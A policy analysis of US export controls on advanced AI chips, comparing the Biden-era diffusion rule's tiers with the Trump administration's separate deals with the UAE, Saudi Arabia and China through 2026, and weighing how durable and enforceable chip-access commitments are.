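A contract with a chip supplier offers limited protection. If Nvidia agrees to deliver chips to a Polish company and BIS then refuses a licence, the contract does not oblige the US government to allow the sale. A contract with the government itself is stronger. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages. The case is a close precedent for offering regulatory relief in exchange for commitments, since the banks had taken on real losses in return for a lighter rule. But a health ministry that received damages for lost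 chips might still be unable to buy others.

A statute is harder to reverse than an agency rule, because repealing it takes a new law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. Congress has already used a statute to offer relief from US export controls to countries that tightened their own. In December 2023, it directed the administration to exempt Australia and the United Kingdom from most licences for defence trade once their export controls were comparable to America's. Australia changed its law, and the exemption began in September 2024. The Australian government knew what standard it had to meet and that Congress had ordered the exemption, while a tier 2 government in 2025 had neither a known standard nor a reward ordered by Congress.

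The chip bills before Congress in 2026 dealt with restrictions instead. The House passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, and the House has since passed a revised one. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that foreign governments were wary of giving the United States such broad power over a service that crosses borders. Tang also describes Senate proposals to let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China. Laws like these would make American restrictions more durable but relief harder to promise, because the officials negotiating with other countries could no longer grant it alone.

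Treaties carry the most diplomatic weight, and they can set out each side's duties, a procedure for disputes and a notice period. A country can still withdraw from one. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice and without a vote in Congress. Six months would be enough for a chip buyer to receive orders already in production but not to build an alternative supply.

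### Does easy withdrawal make the conditions enforceable?

There is a serious case for keeping access easy to withdraw, because future deliveries are the United States' main leverage over a buyer that already has its chips installed and then breaks its promises. If the United States had to keep supplying a state that was passing chips to China, its conditions would have little force. On this view, the arrangement needs access to be insecure, even though that insecurity puts governments off.

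That is a good argument for withdrawing access after a breach, but not for unrelated reasons. No government is known to have given assurances under the diffusion rule, so none can have lost anything in 2025 or 2026 for breaking them. The changes came from an election, a scandal and a new concern about rented chips.

Withdrawals of this kind also weaken enforcement, because a state's reason to comply depends on how much compliance improves its chances of getting chips. Suppose the next batch is worth $100 million to a state, which has a 90% chance of losing it if it cheats and a 10% chance if it complies. Compliance is then worth $80 million. If politics in Washington raises a complying state's chance of losing the chips to 60%, compliance is worth only $30 million. A state that could earn $50 million by reselling chips would then do better to cheat, even though the United States can cut off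 supply as easily as before.

A better arrangement would limit the grounds for withdrawal. It could define what counts as a breach, give the buyer time to correct it and let orders already placed go ahead. The November rule has modest protections of this type, including 30 days for certain shipments already on their way and the 90 days for existing data centres.

American officials would have good reasons to resist going much further. They may learn of smuggling from intelligence they cannot show to the government concerned, and they cannot list every future danger in advance. For example, BIS saw no need to control rented computing power in 2009, but by 2026 it considered this a threat to national security. The United States could keep the right to stop deliveries for new security reasons but compensate buyers that had kept their promises, much as the Supreme Court required in *Winstar*.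 The promise of compensation would make the offer more valuable from the start, and it would cost the government nothing as long as it kept supplying those buyers.

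## Chip access in the deals made after May 2025

While the diffusion rule went unenforced, the Trump administration negotiated chip access with one government at a time. Its largest deal was with the United Arab Emirates, whose companies had needed American licences since 2023 and so stood to gain from an agreement. The deal followed a model that predated the diffusion rule and began with two companies.

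### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the Emirati AI company, and the two companies signed an agreement between themselves, despite its title, "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Microsoft says the agreement is binding, and that it drew it up in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments and then adapted it after hearing from Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Each company promised to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks.

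BIS covered many of the same subjects in the diffusion rule nine months later, but the two arrangements differed in who could enforce them. G42's promises to Microsoft were between the two companies, so the US government's leverage came from the export licences, which it could refuse or revoke. Under licences from the Biden administration, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE. Measured in TPP, that is about 6,800 H100s, or 14% of what the diffusion rule would have allowed each tier 2 country to receive under licences for larger orders.

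Microsoft invested in the UAE under this arrangement. It put its total spending there at $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, including more than $4.6 billion on data centres by the end of 2025. The UAE also agreed, in its deal with the US government, to invest in the United States.

### What the UAE was promised and what arrived

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule. The US and UAE governments announced an "AI Acceleration Partnership" and a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, led by G42 and starting with a 1-gigawatt phase, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* describes the campus's computing power as reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

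The official statements did not specify the number of chips. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* cites press reports of a pending deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and SemiAnalysis wrote that G42 would keep 20% of them. Lennart Heim of RAND calculated that the finished campus could run up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced at the time (The National, 2025).

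Licences came more slowly and for much smaller amounts. Microsoft received the first in September 2025, for newer GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s. If Microsoft converted by TPP, that is only about 5,000 GB300s. When the company announced the licences in November, the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) pointed out that Trump had said the most advanced chips would stay in the United States. According to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, Microsoft saw its own licences as opening the way for Emirati buyers.

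The Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The approval covered up to 35,000 GB300s or their equivalent. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived (UAE Embassy, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*).

The table gives these figures in H100 equivalents, based on CSIS's ratios for the newer chips and the assumption that the 500,000 chips a year would have been GB300s.

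| Stage | Quantity | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the UAE under earlier Microsoft licences | 21,500 A100s | 6,800 |
| Reported plan, May 2025 | 500,000 chips a year | 1.9 million a year |
| Capacity of the finished campus | 2.5 million B200s | 5.7 million |
| Licensed to Microsoft, September 2025 | 60,400 A100s | 19,000 |
| Approved for G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 |
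| Delivered by May 2026 | "First batch" | No figure given |

By November 2025 the United States had approved new chips for the UAE equivalent to about 152,000 H100s. This was 8% of one year's imports under the reported plan, but three times the diffusion rule's basic country allocation. For its first year, the deal gave G42 roughly what it would have received under the diffusion rule, which would have let it install 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 170,000 by the second quarter of 2026 as an approved company.

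Construction also limited how many chips the campus could run. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) said in May that 200 megawatts of the campus would open in 2026. At Heim's rate of about 2 kilowatts a chip, that is enough power for about 100,000 B200s. The embassy's later page gives 500 megawatts for the same year, but EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still reported an expected 200 megawatts in late October 2026.

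### Saudi Arabia

Trump had visited Saudi Arabia earlier that week. SemiAnalysis puts the deal announced there at $600 billion, a figure that covers many industries besides AI. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, agreed to buy chips from Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia said that the first phase would use 18,000 GB300s and that Humain planned to install several hundred thousand chips over five years.

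Humain received its approval on the same day as G42 and for the same quantity. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements when it announced the approvals, so outsiders could not tell what either company had accepted. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as a regulatory precedent and the core of a wider American "Compute Diplomacy", although a government that wanted to follow the precedent would not have known the security terms.

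### What the UAE paid

The UAE offered security measures, money and political alignment. G42 is testing a system that gives American partners a live view of the American chips in its data centres. The UAE Embassy says the system uses cryptography to track every workload and check who is using the cluster. If it works as the embassy describes, it would be a stronger safeguard than the diffusion rule's six-monthly reports, which could have missed a nine-day training run. But the system is a pilot, and Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has called it voluntary.

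The UAE also committed to match its domestic AI spending with investment in American AI infrastructure. Because the investor owns what it buys, this condition costs it only the return it gives up by not investing elsewhere, which may be nothing. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, which describes the ratio as one dollar for one dollar, therefore overstates the cost when it concludes that such a term makes the hardware twice as expensive. If an Emirati fund had to put $10 billion into American data centres and earned 6% a year there instead of 8% elsewhere, the condition would cost it $200 million a year.

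The headline investment figures are a poor measure of what the United States gained, because only investment that a country would not otherwise have made counts as payment for chips. The UAE advertises a $1.4 trillion commitment to its partnership with the United States, but it pledged this in March 2025, before the chip agreement, and was already a large investor there.

A requirement to invest in America suits a country with a sovereign wealth fund. Kenya could meet strict security standards in one data centre and still not have billions of dollars to invest abroad. Investment in America also does nothing to keep chips in Abu Dhabi from reaching China, so it has less to do with the purpose of an export control than guards or customer checks do.

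The UAE joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on technology supply chains, in January 2026, and Al Otaiba says his country is "not hedging" on American technology. That commitment may reassure Washington, but it gives up the kind of leverage that Egypt gained from a small Huawei offer.

### Licence-free access in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further and let approved buyers in the UAE import AI chips without licences. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists these buyers as the UAE's government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) with their subsidiaries. Everyone else in the UAE, including state-owned corporations, still needs a licence, although BIS promised to look favourably on applications involving the Emirati investment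 company MGX. The law firm Greenberg Traurig therefore warned that some Emirati businesses might benefit less in practice than the headlines suggested.

The stated reasons for easing chip exports to the UAE had little to do with data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's defence partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. It also mentions Emirati efforts against diversion and the matching investments. The same rule eased access to military equipment, satellites and spacecraft. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) links this combination to the UAE's growing part in Washington's Iran strategy. Because the rule covered all these goods together, nobody can separate what the UAE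 gave in exchange for the chips from what it gave for the rest.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. The rule does not define the phrase. G42 plans to have mainly American owners, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

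This is a heavier condition than anything in the diffusion rule, under which foreign companies had to cut ties with China but could stay foreign. It would also change who benefits. The UAE has spent years building G42 into a national champion, and an American G42 would answer to American law and shareholders, though its data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi. BIS used corporate nationality in a similar way in November 2026, when it exempted American-owned buyers from its new licence requirements in five countries.

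The short approval makes enforcement easier because the United States can stop G42's licence-free imports by letting the approval expire, without having to prove a violation. But G42 needs to plan years ahead, and nine months of certain access is a weak basis for a campus that will take much longer to build.

Critics doubted that the UAE had earned its new export status. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that helping against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports the fear that G42 could rent its computing power to China. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen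 AI security*).

The law restricts rentals to China more tightly than the critics feared. Under the July rule, an approved buyer remains subject to the end-use and end-user restrictions in Part 744 of the export regulations. BIS placed its November control on remote access in that part, as Morrison Foerster show. A supplier that knows G42 will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies therefore still needs a licence. Sobolik's doubt about physical and network security is harder to answer, because the July rule contains no security standard for G42's buildings.

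Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said that the decision "smells like" an illegal pay-to-play scheme, pointing to financial ties between Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42. Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Published standards would have given both sides something to check the decision against, though they would not have ruled out favouritism.

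### The American AI exports programme

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025. Under the programme, American companies form consortia and offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The government selects packages and supports them with diplomacy and export finance, including loans and guarantees.

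The order requires each package under the programme to comply with export controls, so a buyer that needs a licence still has to get one. The programme is closer to a subsidy than an exemption, so it could help a government that has permission to buy chips but cannot afford them.

So far the programme appears to have had little effect on who gets controlled chips. In October 2025 the Commerce Department was still asking industry how the consortia should work, a month after Microsoft had received its licences for the UAE. In its statement on G42 and Humain, the department credited the administration's AI Action Plan and the agreements with the two governments. The chip provisions of the July 2026 rule are likewise based on the May 2025 framework. The American offer to Egypt was the kind of package the programme is supposed to produce, and it came only after Huawei had made a bid.

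### A draft that would have made the deals general

In early 2026 the administration considered turning the Gulf terms into a worldwide rule. BIS sent a regulation called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February. According to the official description, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), the regulation would rescind parts of the diffusion rule and offer a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad.

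Press reports in early March described a draft with three sizes of order, as Tom's Hardware sets out:

| Size of order | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 GB300s | Faster licence review |
| Between 1,000 and 200,000 | Authorisation before applying for a licence, disclosure of business activities, possible inspections |
| 200,000 or more for one owner in one country | Security assurances from the government and investment in American AI infrastructure |

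The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalise the approach of the Middle East agreements.

The draft had more in common with the diffusion rule than the denial implied. Both set quantities in advance, imposed stricter conditions on large buyers, and required government involvement in the largest purchases. The draft's quantities were larger, since 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the old small-order limit, and 200,000 equal about 760,000. But the draft also covered the eighteen allies that had been in tier 1. In March 2026 a German company could buy 2,000 GB300s without a licence, whereas under the draft it would have needed permission even to apply for one. Once the draft's terms applied generally, most countries would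 again have had to bargain for access they already had.

BIS withdrew the regulation from review on 13 March, about a week after the reports. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* attributes the withdrawal to opposition from the American AI industry and says that the rule "was revoked", although it had never taken effect. The administration then turned to a narrower issue, Chinese customers renting chips abroad, and regulated it that November. No general rule has required a foreign buyer to invest in the United States in return for chips.

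### China

China obtained relief from US chip export controls without joining any arrangement. On 15 January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny applications to export certain chips to China and Macau, and began to review them case by case. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as an H100 and more memory. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

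BIS attached conditions, many of which protect American customers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American buyers. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed 50% of the total shipped for use in the United States since that chip went on sale. If American customers had received 1 million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000, ten times what the diffusion rule would have let India buy in larger, licensed orders over three years.

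Other conditions concern security. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, list remote users from China and seven other places, and confirm that no military user will have access. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. These duties all fall on companies, while the Chinese government gives no assurances, accepts no inspections and does not have to align its policies with US policy.

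The rule also does not limit the size of the models that Chinese companies may train, although the diffusion rule would have set such a limit for approved companies from Brazil or the UAE. But if a model is trained on H200s rented from a computing provider, nobody may transfer its weights to users not named in the licence application unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open model trained on rented H200s.

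In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold in China, and in December Trump announced that the United States would take 25% on H200 sales there. BIS's rule does not mention this payment, which the government collects through a 25% tariff that Trump imposed on 14 January. The tariff applies because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and the testing requirement means that they must enter the United States on the way to China. Charging for the export itself would have been legally risky, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

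Few chip sales to China followed. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in revenue from the weaker H20 in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and the American government's 15% share of that would be about $7.5 million. China blocked the H200, and Nvidia had earned nothing from it there by April 2026, so the 25% charge had raised no money for the government.

The argument for the rule is that American sales would slow Huawei's growth and keep Chinese developers working with Nvidia's software. BIS says the change will secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. But each chip China buys reduces the advantage in computing power that the controls exist to protect. China refused the chips, so neither argument was tested.

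The rule also gave governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's reason to conclude that being an important market counts for as much as good behaviour when the United States offers chips. The UAE invested money, tracked its chips and supported a war, and it received better chips than China did. But American officials offered China a useful chip without requiring any commitment, mainly because they thought the sale would serve American interests.

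### General tiers and separate deals compared

| | The diffusion rule's tiers | The separate deals |
|---|---|---|
| What buyers gave | Security measures, fewer ties to China, limits on training | Security measures, investment in the United States, diplomatic and military support |
| Transparency | Detailed terms for companies, almost none for governments | Names and quantities published, few security terms |
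| Equal treatment | The same allocation for all of tier 2, with no reasons given for the tiers | Terms depend on what each government has to offer |
| Speed | Unknown, since BIS never enforced the rule | Four months for Microsoft's licences, six for G42's approval |
| Control of diversion | Licences or reports for most large shipments worldwide | Close attention to a few sites, little elsewhere until November 2026 |

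The clear advantage of the separate deals is that they delivered chips. G42 got its approval six months after the May 2025 announcement and some hardware within about a year. That is still slow, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, says the company spent more than two years building a record as a trusted partner. The July 2026 rule is meant to speed up decisions by giving the Commerce Secretary 30 days to rule on each new company that applies for licence-free access.

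Supporters of the deals also value the capital they bring. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, asks how the United States could win the AI race without partners who have money and energy and will reinvest "dollar for dollar" in America. McGurk now advises Cisco, a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that Gulf data centres built on American technology can spread that technology through Africa and South Asia faster than China spreads its own. The Biden administration similarly hoped that the world's AI would run on American technology.

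Deals with individual countries can include stricter safeguards against chip diversion than a general rule, but a general rule covers more countries. Officials negotiating with the UAE could ask for live monitoring of a particular cluster, a condition that no general rule would have imposed on 150 countries. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to track sensitive goods. But smugglers can route chips through other countries, and from May 2025 most of Southeast Asia was outside the licensing system. After the November rule, House Democrats asked for records of how officials had handled the investigation of Megaspeed in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A worldwide licence requirement would have given BIS an application on file for each large order, though it would not have stopped every sham buyer.

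This is the main reason defenders of tiers, such as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, wanted to repair the diffusion rule instead of scrapping it. Critics, including Nvidia and the Trump administration, objected to the burden on buyers who posed no risk. A government can combine the two approaches by requiring licences or reports everywhere and negotiating special terms with a few large buyers. The March 2026 draft was an attempt to do this, but it would also have put new burdens on allies.

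The UAE made concessions in its separate deal and ended with more chip access than it had before. Its companies needed licences in 2024, but by July 2026 the most important of them did not. By the baseline test, the UAE did better from this deal than most tier 2 countries could have done from the diffusion rule.

Each deal also sets a precedent that other governments can cite. After the war with Iran began, UAE officials approached the White House and pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. Saudi Arabia can now point to the UAE, since Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same approval as the UAE's G42 in November 2025 but no share in the licence-free access of July 2026. The UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement included a promise that no neighbour would get better terms. The Commerce Department announced no such promise with the chip approvals,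 so a government that settles early risks seeing a later one get better terms.
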